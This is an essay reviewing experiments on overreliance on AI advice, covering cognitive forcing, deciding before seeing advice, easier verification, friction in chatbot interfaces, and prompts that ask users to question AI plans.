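The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it classes as high risk reoffend. Officials see the rating first and then confirm or modify it, so they may never form their own judgement.

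Wrong AI suggestions can also sway experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Anchoring may not explain all of this drop, because some readers may have knowingly deferred to a system that had been right so far.

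### Three ways to withhold advice

Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten.

The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its errors. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest. With each suggestion, it listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with estimates of how much each replacement would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar its flavour would be.

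Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. Three designs added forcing:

- Participants made a decision alone, then saw the suggestion and could update their answer.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

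Each person used two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each. The table combines the two plain designs and the three forcing designs, and shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
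| AI's wrong ingredient chosen (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points and more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people who used no AI still did much better on those questions, so forcing only partly undid the harm of bad advice.

Buçinca and colleagues did not report a separate result for correct advice, so the last row of the table is an estimate based on their other figures and the AI's error rate of one in four. By this estimate, the forcing designs reduced acceptance of correct advice by about five points. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, that loss nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on the questions it got wrong, which explains why overall accuracy barely changed.

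On the same estimate, discrimination rose from about 8 points to 19. This is encouraging because it means forcing did more than make people sceptical. But the estimate uses rounded averages, and the result was weaker for the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement. For that decision, people followed the AI's wrong suggestion 30% of the time with plain explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that was not significant.

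The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over the button or the wait, though it may have been too small to detect a difference.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). On average they also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though not significantly so, and found the task about equally difficult with both. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Much of their evidence is a correlation, in which people who trusted and liked their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. We would expect that correlation if trusting people accept more advice, whatever the design.

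### Who benefits from having to think

Forcing may be most helpful to people who already like to think. Buçinca and colleagues used four questions to measure need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. Forcing cut overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the second drop was not significant. When the AI was wrong, high scorers also got the complete decision right significantly more often with forcing (11%, up from 2%), while low scorers' improvement from 3% to 6% was not significant.

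Based on these results, the researchers warned that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups and suggested adapting it to the person. The evidence for a widening gap is weaker than it first appears. When the AI was wrong, low scorers also became much better at choosing the right ingredient, from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29% for high scorers. The researchers tested each group separately, and finding a significant effect in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ.

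Later evidence supports this, though. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking).

High scorers also disliked forcing more than low scorers did, even though they enjoy effortful thought. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5 with forcing, and they preferred the plain designs. Low scorers' ratings did not change significantly.

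### Who goes first

Buçinca and colleagues combined asking users to decide first with two other forms of cognitive forcing. Other researchers have tested only whether it helps for users to decide before seeing the AI's advice, and their results are less favourable.

In their first experiment, Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases, one of which came with a wrong AI assessment. In that case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But in the two cases where the AI was right, only 35.1% of those who judged first got both right, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

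In the first comparison, the participants who decided first had not yet received any advice, so it mainly shows how advice changes people's judgements, not whether deciding first works. For a designer, the more important figure is how many were correct after they had seen the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. By then only 43.2% were correct, against 34.2% in the group that saw the assessment first, and the difference was not significant.

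Few people in either group accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright (10 of 74 who judged first and 15 of 76 who did not). Most of the other errors were compromises. For example, when the testimony suggested innocence and the AI indicated guilt, people often chose a "medium" probability of guilt. People who had judged first still made these compromises.

Professionals may hold on to their first judgement more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then clicked a button to see the assessment, after which they could revise their diagnosis.

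The AI marked a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%, which allowed a test of anchoring. Findings just below and just above 60% should look similar on the X-ray, so a jump in diagnoses at that point is probably due to the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who decided first reported 25% and 40%.

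Anchoring was weaker for findings critical to the animal's health. For these, radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately agreed with 67% of its flags, while those who decided first agreed with 65%. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined critical findings more carefully whatever the AI indicated. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation.

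Less anchoring did not make diagnoses more accurate. Radiologists were 91% accurate overall when they saw the AI's assessment immediately and 90% accurate when they decided first, while the AI alone was 94% accurate. For the findings experts were most likely to agree on, the researchers analyzed correct and wrong advice separately.

| | AI shown immediately | Radiologist decides first |
|---|---|---|
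| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

If these differences are real, deciding first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time. With so few radiologists, differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they fit the pattern of friction reducing the influence of both good and bad advice.

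Radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and those 70 were about 5% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, they probably dismissed a lot of useful advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reconsidering a diagnosis takes mental effort, and they cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision they have invested in.

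The radiologists who decided first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, while those who didn't decide first found it useful for 36%, though the difference was not significant. Those who decided first also agreed less that the AI made them faster (2.5 against 4.2 out of 7), but both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image.

Seeing the AI's assessment immediately may have made radiologists more likely to seek a second opinion. When they identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the assessment immediately said they would consult a colleague in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who decided first. These rates varied widely between individuals. Still, the radiologists who decided first rarely said they would act on this kind of disagreement with the AI, which limits its value as a warning.

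Earlier studies also had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found that people made slightly better predictions when they made an initial prediction before seeing the algorithm's, while a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton detected no anchoring and no difference in performance.

### Experiments with language models

Unlike a red triangle, a language model can explain why it disagrees, which might make people more willing to revise a first answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the timing of AI advice with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors worked on written cases based on real patients. One group could use the AI from the start. The other first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. The assistant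 gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, and criticised both.

Doctors scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's advice first and 82% when they decided first. Their answers before they consulted the AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the two orders was not significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a small advantage for deciding first to one of nearly eight points for seeing the advice first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, doctors scored significantly higher when they saw the advice first, by 8.9 percentage points.

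The doctors were much more willing than the veterinary radiologists to revise their answers. After they saw the AI's second opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The assistant's written comparison may have helped, since it showed them where their answer differed from the AI's and why. But it also makes it harder to compare deciding first with seeing the AI's advice first, because doctors who decided first received it automatically while the others had to request it.

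Everett and colleagues did not separate cases where the model's advice was right from those where it was wrong, so the trial provides no rates of overreliance or underreliance. It also leaves unclear whether making doctors decide first helps them resist bad advice from a language model. It does show that advice can improve a decision someone has already made.

The transcripts showed a problem specific to conversational assistants. The AI was supposed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but it seems to have anchored on that answer. In a sample of 58 cases, when the AI had received the doctor's three initial diagnoses, its own list included all of them 48% of the time. When it had not received them, its list fully matched doctors' initial diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

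This undermines one of the main reasons for deciding first. If the boiler owner types "I think I should replace it" and the assistant agrees, the owner may take this as independent confirmation, even though the assistant has partly repeated the owner's view. In Everett and colleagues' trial, instructing the model to ignore the user's answer did not prevent this. A safer design would generate the advice before the model receives the user's decision, then show it only after the user has committed.

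Bo and colleagues report both kinds of error. Their experiment measured how much inappropriate reliance remains after people answer first, and how further friction changes it. It can't show how much answering first helped, because everyone answered before seeing the advice. These are the results for the law-school questions, counting only cases where the first answer differed from the advice.

| | Overreliance | Underreliance | Discrimination |
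|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 14 points |
| Reasoning without the final answer | 37% | 42% | 21 points |

Even after committing to an answer, people given plain advice switched to it in more than half the cases where it was no better than their own answer. They followed good advice only slightly more often than bad advice. Answering first therefore offers limited protection against bad advice, at least on difficult questions where people have little reason to be confident in their own answer.

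The higher underreliance with highlighting and with the missing answer was not statistically significant, but the drawback of extra friction was clearer in the bean-counting task. People who got the reasoning without the final estimate had to do the last calculation themselves. When any movement towards the advice counted as reliance, overreliance fell from 85% to 57%, but underreliance rose from 9% to 33%, and both changes were significant. Many people apparently decided that the calculation was not worth the trouble. Relative to the time spent on their first answer, people in this group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who received the estimate directly.

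People also did not seem to know when they had chosen well. On the law questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. Asking users to reconsider only when they feel unsure would miss many of these errors.

### Is it surprising that thinking helps?

In a blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman says she is disappointed with research on cognitive forcing. She first asks whether "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions". If a pause is enough, people were not really deliberating before, and the problem seems less interesting. She also worries that a simple story about automatic and deliberate thinking leaves out that different people may be careless for different reasons.

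Her more serious point is that the hardest errors may occur when people deliberate from mistaken beliefs. If the boiler owner believes that every boiler over ten years old is unsafe, they will choose "replace" however long they think. If the assistant also wrongly recommends replacement, the two answers agree and nothing prompts the owner to look again. Deciding first can expose the assistant's error only if the owner hasn't made the same one.

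Hullman gives several replies to her own objection. An obvious remedy may still have a large effect compared with the alternatives, and a simple solution does not make an important problem trivial. She also thinks it is better to credit an interruption for improving people's decisions than to credit a clever new explanation that happened to come with it. In a follow-up comment, she proposes using cognitive forcing as a baseline. Researchers testing a new kind of explanation would compare it with simply making people stop and think, and would claim an advantage only if the explanation did better.

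This proposal would make many results easier to interpret. But the objection also depends on forcing working reliably, and the evidence for that is mixed. Radiologists who decided first were no more accurate, and three forcing designs failed in the experiment on violence risk. It may be unsurprising that thinking changes some decisions, but it is much less obvious that a particular interface will make people think about the right thing, or that their own thinking will be better than the advice.

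### Making checking cheaper

Another objection is that people who accept advice without checking it may have good reasons. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If so, making answers easier to check should reduce overreliance, and might do so as much as forcing users to decide first, without making them do the whole task themselves.

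Suppose the boiler owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant's recommendation is wrong, and that following a wrong one would waste £1,000. A check that always caught the error would save £100 on average. If checking takes an afternoon of phone calls that the owner values at £150, skipping the check is reasonable. If the assistant shows the repair quote, the replacement quote and the expected fuel savings side by side, the owner can check the comparison in a few minutes, so checking is worthwhile.

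Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes how Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by having online participants work with an AI to find the correct exit from easy, medium and hard mazes. Some participants received only the AI's answer, while others also received one of several explanations. Written turn-by-turn directions were laborious to check because people had to trace each step through the maze. The easiest explanation to check drew the AI's route in red until it hit a barrier and in blue after that, so people could see at a glance if the route was wrong.

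The written directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This helps explain why AI explanations have so often disappointed, since many add text without making errors easier to find.

The account also fits Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. When the AI overlooked the rice on a plate, for example, its explanation compared replacements for a different ingredient. To discover the error, participants had to look at the picture and work out which ingredient had the most carbohydrates. That was the task itself, so checking the AI's suggestion took no less work than solving the task alone. Plain explanations did little to stop people from following wrong suggestions.

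Making answers easier to check also has limits. The user must be able to verify some part of the answer quickly, and a medical diagnosis or a forecast often has no error as easy to spot as a route that runs through a wall. People also have to think the check is worthwhile. If the boiler owner believes the assistant is wrong only once in a thousand times, the expected saving falls to £1, and even a two-minute check may seem like a waste. And people may skip even an easy check, as many did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where the requirements were on the screen.

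Asking users to decide first can also make the AI's answer easier to check, because users who have already solved a problem can compare the answer with their own. The drawback is that they have to solve every problem, including the many that the AI would have got right. When an answer is easy to check without solving the problem first, users can put a little effort into checking each one and save the rest for those that look wrong.

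Partial explanations show part of a solution and leave the user to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* reports two 2025 experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, on whether this engages people enough to catch errors. People relied less on incorrect answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but a complete solution reduced that reliance further. This suggests that people benefit more from having every step to check than from having to work out the missing ones. When an assistant can show complete working that is easy to verify, hiding part of it to make the user think is probably a mistake.

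## Making users supply part of the work

People also ask chatbots for stories, speeches and product ideas, which have no right answer to check. For this kind of work, designers can add a co-creation step, where the user must supply ideas, text or reasoning before the assistant continues. If the boiler owner wanted to complain to an installer, the assistant might ask for the first few sentences of the letter before writing the rest.

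Researchers can't score a story as right or wrong, so they have mostly measured whether users feel it is theirs, whether they remember it and how hard they had to work. Quality matters too, but no independent judges rated the texts in the writing experiments described here.

### Six chatbots with friction

Chen and Gero used GPT-4o to build six chatbots with friction, two for each of the three mechanisms in their classification.

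- Think Multiplier: the user must write a prompt of at least 20 words, and the reply is at most about half as long as the prompt.
- User Echo: after sending a request, the user must draft a tentative answer. The assistant then comments on the draft and builds on it.
- Hold Reveal: the reply stays blurred unless the user holds down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which takes both hands.
- Timer Lockout: the user slides a timer to see the reply for 15 seconds, then has to slide it again. The interface also blocks copying.
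- Less is More: each reply is a single sentence.
- Elenchus: the assistant replies only with questions that challenge the user's premises, in the manner of Socrates.

Twenty-four people used all six, plus an ordinary chatbot and a text box with no AI, in an order that varied between participants. Each time, they wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words on a topic that required no research, such as nuclear power or universal basic income, then rated their workload and their sense of owning the text.

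After all eight paragraphs and a short interview, participants did 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory. They then wrote down as much of each paragraph as they could remember, and two researchers scored the result from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

The table combines the averages for the ordinary chatbot with the differences that Chen and Gero reported.

| | Time (minutes) | Workload compared with ordinary chatbot | Ownership (out of 5) | Recall (0 to 1) |
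|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 3.2 | – | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Think Multiplier | 6.6 | +5.7 | 3.9 | 0.61 |
| User Echo | 5.2–5.4 | +2.1 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Hold Reveal | 5.2–5.4 | +4.6 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| Timer Lockout | 5.2–5.4 | +5.7 | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Less is More | 5.2–5.4 | +4.6 | 3.4 | 0.59 |
| Elenchus | 6.1 | +5.6 | 4.3 | 0.78 |
| Writing unaided | 4.5 | +3.4 | 4.7 | 0.88 |

All six designs increased workload and ownership, and they took significantly longer than the ordinary chatbot. All except User Echo also significantly improved recall, and Elenchus improved it the most.

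Participants finished faster, felt more ownership and remembered more when they wrote without AI (the last row of the table) than with any of the six designs. They also reported less workload than with every design except User Echo. Friction therefore made using AI somewhat more like writing unaided, but it took longer than writing unaided. The extra time would be worth it if it led to better paragraphs, but nobody rated the paragraphs, and participants thought they had performed about equally well in every condition.

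Friction might compare better in longer work. Most people can write 60 words of opinion in under five minutes, so an assistant can't help them much. With a twenty-page report, even an assistant that only asked questions might save time.

Participants also took a recognition test, picking out a sentence from their own paragraph. The other three options were a paraphrase, a sentence with the opposite meaning and a sentence on an unrelated topic. About 63% chose correctly when they had written the paragraph with the ordinary chatbot. The reported gains imply that everyone chose correctly with Less is More, and all but one person did with Elenchus. The other designs did not significantly improve recognition.

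Memory may not fully explain this result. GPT-4o wrote both the three wrong options and the ordinary chatbot's text, so a sentence in the participant's own words would have stood out from the wrong options, but one copied from the chatbot would not. The recall test has a similar weakness. Participants saw the topics again as a reminder, and someone who had argued for their own opinion on nuclear power could probably reconstruct the argument without remembering the paragraph.

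### Where the effort goes

The interviews support Chen and Gero's conclusion that effort helps when it goes into the text and not into managing the interface. One participant said that Think Multiplier led to better answers because most of the points came from their own thoughts. Another said Elenchus's questions helped them work out what to think about. The same person described Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal as "cognitive overload", because they were coping with the sudden loss of information instead of developing their ideas. With Hold Reveal, one participant had no hand free to scroll.

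Questions that help one person form an opinion can obstruct someone who already has one. One participant already knew what they wanted to argue and needed evidence for it, so they found more questions from Elenchus frustrating.

People also changed how they worked. They sent an average of six messages to Less is More, compared with two to the ordinary chatbot. One participant asked it for a thesis statement, then a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples in turn. With User Echo, another participant wrote down what they knew about the benefits of space exploration, then asked the assistant to combine these notes with its own points in a short summary. With Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout, some people asked for shorter replies that they could take in before the text disappeared.

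Other participants found workarounds. One got past Think Multiplier's minimum by adding long strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, despite the interface's check against repetition. Another pasted the assistant's earlier replies into new prompts. Since a longer prompt allowed a longer reply, this padding may also have gotten them more AI text. Chen and Gero do not report how many people did this, but participants' complaints help explain it. One objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words", and another felt they were writing for the sake of writing.

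The recall scores support Chen and Gero's conclusion less well than the interviews do. Timer Lockout produced the second-largest gain in recall, even though it was one of the most frustrating designs. One participant called having to reveal the text again "a waste of time". User Echo, which directed people's effort directly toward the task by asking for their ideas, produced the smallest gain.

The scores may depend on how much of the final text people have to write themselves. With User Echo, the assistant could still supply a complete paragraph for users to adopt once they had submitted a draft. Elenchus supplied no prose. Timer Lockout blocked copying, and one participant said of it, "I just wrote it myself." Chen and Gero mention a related finding from psychology, the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it.

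If this explanation is right, an ordinary chatbot that blocked copying might produce much of the same benefit with less annoyance, but the experiment didn't include one. The six designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which feature of a design caused its effect.

User Echo raised ownership ratings by only about one point, but when participants looked back over all the designs in the interviews, they named it second most often as the friction that gave them the greatest sense of ownership. They liked being asked for their own view before the assistant gave one. The ratings and interviews may differ partly because people define ownership differently. Seventeen of the 24 participants said it depended on how much of the work they had done compared with the AI, 14 said it depended on whether the ideas were theirs, and many gave both definitions. User Echo fits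 the second definition better.

The experiment was small, and each person used each design once, for a few minutes. The memory tests took place in the same session of about an hour, so they don't show what people would remember a week later. The experiment also didn't measure judgement or accuracy. The topics were matters of opinion and the researchers planted no errors, so the results don't show whether any of the six designs would have helped people notice a false claim.

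### Getting people to write longer prompts

Think Multiplier builds on earlier research into prompt length. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked 31 people to produce stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Each person wrote one story alone and had GPT-3.5 write the others from prompts of different lengths.

| | Ownership (out of 7) | Mental demand (out of 7) |
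|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Story written without AI | 6.3 | 4.1 |

People who wrote longer prompts put more of the plot into them, and the stories resembled their prompts more closely. By writing a long prompt, users tell the assistant what they want, as they would by answering a clarifying question. Several participants said they felt more ownership because they could see their own details in the story.

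The longest prompts were about as long as the story itself. They took an average of 8.4 minutes to write, compared with 9.5 minutes for a whole story, and were about as mentally demanding, but people felt much less ownership of the result than when they wrote the story themselves. In a second experiment, with 34 people, participants felt no more ownership with prompts of 200 to 250 words than with prompts of 150 to 200. Beyond a certain prompt length, writers who want to feel that a story is their own would do better to write it themselves.

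A strict minimum length would annoy people who only want a quick answer, so Joshi and Vogel also tested a gentler form of friction. Users could send a short prompt, but the shorter it was, the longer they had to hold down the submit button. When the maximum hold was 20 seconds, a 15-word prompt required 18 seconds, and a prompt of 150 words or more required no hold.

In an experiment with 156 people, this raised the average prompt length from 35 words to 77. A maximum hold of 60 seconds worked no better than one of 20 seconds. A progress bar without any hold had no effect, so the increase came from the hold and not from the hint that a longer prompt would be better.

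Responses to the delay varied more than the averages show. Of the 63 people who had to hold the button, 32 added words to their first prompt after they discovered the delay, and 17 of them added at least 50. Another 29 kept their prompts the same length. Some of them had written long prompts from the start, but others decided holding the button was easier than writing. One person said the delay "got me to think more" about the story. For people who just hold the button, the design only adds a wait.

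That experiment did not compare ownership between the groups. Joshi and Vogel (2025) did compare it, in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, by having 29 people use an ordinary prompt box, the hold button and a slider that had to be moved up and down repeatedly. Sending a 15-word prompt with the slider took 203 movements. The button and the slider both led to longer prompts and a stronger sense of ownership than the ordinary box, but also to more effort and frustration.

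The median prompt was 35 words with the hold button and 49 with the slider, well short of the 150 words that would have removed the friction, so at least half of the participants did some holding or sliding. This makes it hard to tell whether people felt more ownership of the story because they had put more of themselves into the prompt or because they had worked harder to get it. The researchers also had everyone use the ordinary box first so that the frictions would not influence how much people wrote in it, but this means that practice could explain some of the difference.

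In a follow-up with 30 people, the interface offered AI suggestions for expanding the prompt when users paused. Prompts became longer still, but users' sense of ownership did not increase, possibly because the extra details no longer felt like their own ideas. This suggests that length alone is not enough. If so, a minimum prompt length is the wrong target, since people can reach it with padding, pasted text or somebody else's suggestions.

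### Designers who welcomed friction and designers who didn't

In design work, people settling on the first decent idea and no longer looking for others, which researchers call design fixation, is a bigger worry than people accepting a wrong answer. *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making AI ideas harder to read would encourage designers to treat them as raw material.

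Six designers each did four seven-minute tasks, such as planning an app to help students work in groups. In the first task, the AI's ideas appeared normally. In the second, the interface hid every other word, and in the third, it showed the ideas slowly, one word at a time. In the fourth, the AI described its ideas only through cryptic metaphors.

Four of the designers found ways to use most of this friction. They picked keywords out of the incomplete text or came up with their own ideas while they waited. One turned the metaphor of a labyrinth into an idea for a game. Another, who never copied whole ideas from AI anyway, hardly noticed the missing words and produced the most ideas with the metaphors.

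The other two disliked all of it. One said, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on." This designer had copied the AI's ideas word for word when they appeared normally, which is the habit the friction was supposed to break. Kocaballi and colleagues point out that the people who rely on AI the most may be the least willing to put up with friction. They will probably switch to an assistant without it if they can.

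The researchers attribute the split to "friction disposition", a readiness to treat an obstacle as an invitation, which they connect to tolerance for ambiguity. The evidence for this is weak because they judged each designer's tolerance from remarks in an interview before the tasks, such as "I just don't see the point of staring at a blank page anymore". That remark is about wanting help from AI, not about coping with ambiguity, and it isn't surprising that people who use AI to save time dislike an AI that slows them down.

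People who enjoy thinking may not generally welcome friction. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals, participants with a high need for cognition disliked cognitive forcing more than the others did. The tasks in the two studies were very different, though, and designers may enjoy a puzzle in a brainstorming session that they would resent in a nutrition quiz. Everyone in the brainstorming study also did the tasks in the same order, so the designer who gave up at the metaphors may just have been tired by then. That study is useful for ideas about who accepts friction, but six participants are too few to show how common each reaction is.

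### A form and a summary

*Interaction Friction in AI* (Malaguti, 2024), a laboratory study in Montreal, tested much milder additions to a chatbot, on office tasks instead of creative ones. It asked 34 people to imagine that they worked for a company and needed to order a laptop, claim an expense or request payslips. One group used an ordinary chatbot, a second had a window above the chat that summarised the request, and a third could see and fill in the relevant form next to the chat. Everyone also did some tasks without AI.

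Neither addition made a significant difference compared with the ordinary chatbot on any of the six measures: usefulness, confidence in the output, trust, sense of control, mental effort (estimated from pupil size) and time. The only significant differences were between the two additions. People rated the chatbot with the summary as more useful than the one with the form (5.9 against 5.3 out of 7) and felt more in control with it (78 against 71 out of 100).

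The thesis abstract nevertheless says that controlled friction improves users' perceptions and decision-making. The results don't support either claim, and the study didn't measure the quality of people's decisions, since it defined performance as the time taken. *Investigating Interaction Friction in Generative AI*, a later conference abstract by Malaguti, Karran and colleagues (2025), more accurately reports that friction did not significantly improve perceived usefulness or affect task performance.

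These results are also only weak evidence that friction fails. The study had only about eleven people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It is also doubtful that the additions were frictions, because tasks took less time with them, averaging 131 seconds with the summary and 148 with the form, compared with 159 with the ordinary chatbot. The summary was probably a convenience, since it saved people from scrolling back through the conversation.

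### Ownership, memory and judgement

Co-creation steps can make people feel that a text is theirs and remember more of it. This doesn't necessarily mean that they judge the AI's contribution better, and there are arguments on both sides.

One argument in favour is that people who feel responsible for a letter have a reason to check what it says. Joshi and Vogel cite research that links ownership to a stronger sense of responsibility. Some of Chen and Gero's participants also understood ownership as being able to explain and defend the text, which is hard to do without having thought about it. Memory can help people catch mistakes later. If the boiler owner remembers that the letter gives 3 March as the installation date, they may notice when the invoice gives another. Having to build a paragraph out of single sentences also makes people at least read them, which they might not do if they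 could paste a finished paragraph.

However, ownership rose with all six of Chen and Gero's designs, including the one that made people hold down four keys. If holding down keys raises ownership, higher ownership is poor evidence that people have thought more carefully. Ownership can also make people defensive. Joshi and Vogel cite research linking it to territorial behaviour when people write together, and a writer who is protective of a paragraph may be slow to admit that part of it is wrong. The veterinary radiologists who committed to a diagnosis first were similarly slow to revise it.

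Improving memory has a similar drawback, because people can remember a false statement as well as a true one. If the assistant gets the installation date wrong and the owner rewrites the sentence in their own words, they may remember the wrong date better than if they had pasted it, and might then confidently repeat it to the installer.

Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions comes closest to a direct test. Participants accepted more faulty responses when the error was in a part of the decision they had answered a question about. Choosing between two options is a much smaller contribution than drafting a paragraph, and people who draft more may well check more. But the result shows that people can contribute to an answer and still check it less carefully.

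On balance, users' sense of ownership and recall of the work are weak evidence of better judgement. Both can still be valuable in themselves, for example in a wedding speech or a personal letter.

To find out whether co-creation steps improve judgement, researchers could repeat Chen and Gero's experiment with factual topics and plant false statements in some of the replies. They would count how many of the false statements, and how many of the true ones, people kept in their paragraphs. Elenchus would need a different test because it offers questions instead of statements. Its users would have few AI errors to copy, so they would look careful on this measure even if their judgement had not improved. The same is true of people who write without AI.

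## Prompts that make users question the AI's answer

Designers can also let the assistant do all the work, then ask the user to examine the result before using it. Zheng and colleagues proposed such a question but did not test it. Other researchers have tested several similar prompts.

Suppose the assistant has recommended a new boiler and drawn up a plan for buying one. The table shows five ways to make the owner look at the plan again.

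| Type of prompt | What the boiler owner might see |
|---|---|
| Name the hidden assumptions | "What does this plan take for granted?" |
| Imagine a changed step | "What would happen if the installer couldn't come until winter?" |
| Turn an explanation into a question | "If a boiler is twelve years old, does it follow that it will soon fail?" |
| Read a short critique | "This comparison leaves out the cost of removing the old boiler." |
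| Inspect highlighted passages | The estimate of fuel savings appears in orange, as possibly wrong |

Users who are asked about assumptions or changed steps have to find any fault themselves, while those shown a critique or a highlight only have to judge whether a possible fault is real. Judging takes less effort, but a critique or highlight works only if it points to the right place.

### Questions about a plan

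Some assistants show a plan of their steps along with a long piece of work. A plan is quicker to check than a full draft, but people may accept a plausible plan as readily as a plausible answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice its errors. They asked 214 people online to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error.

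| Writing task | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Library notice (a warm-up) | None |
| Report on user reviews of an app | A step that emphasises the positives, although many reviews were negative |
| Persuasive essay on a policy issue | None |
| Clearer version of council meeting minutes | A missing step |
| Short summary of a news article | Irrelevant steps |

GPT-4o wrote the plans and drafts in advance, and each error in a plan carried over into the draft. The report on the app, for example, described users' experience as largely positive and played down their complaints about unreliable syncing.

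Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were to use. What happened next depended on their group:

- No prompt (60 people): they clicked a "Proceed" button.
- Assumptions (45 people): they picked at least one step of the plan and answered a question about what it assumed. They could choose from two suggested answers or write their own.
- What-if (50 people): they picked the most critical step and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed.
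- Both (59 people): they answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question.

Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback for the AI, with a possible bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted people as overreliant if they accepted a faulty plan or draft in their feedback, and as underreliant if they rejected an error-free one. Even the group with no prompt had to look for improvements, which most chatbots don't require of users.

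Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008). No other difference in overreliance was significant, so neither prompt reliably reduced overreliance compared with no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues show the four rates in a bar chart without giving exact values, but their reported effect size implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points between the two prompts.

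The abstract states the result more strongly, describing the assumptions prompt as the one that "most effectively reduced overreliance". This suggests a reduction compared with no prompt, which the experiment did not establish. A gap between two prompts can arise because one helps or because the other does harm, and the what-if group judged the AI's work slightly less accurately than the group with no prompt, though the difference was not significant.

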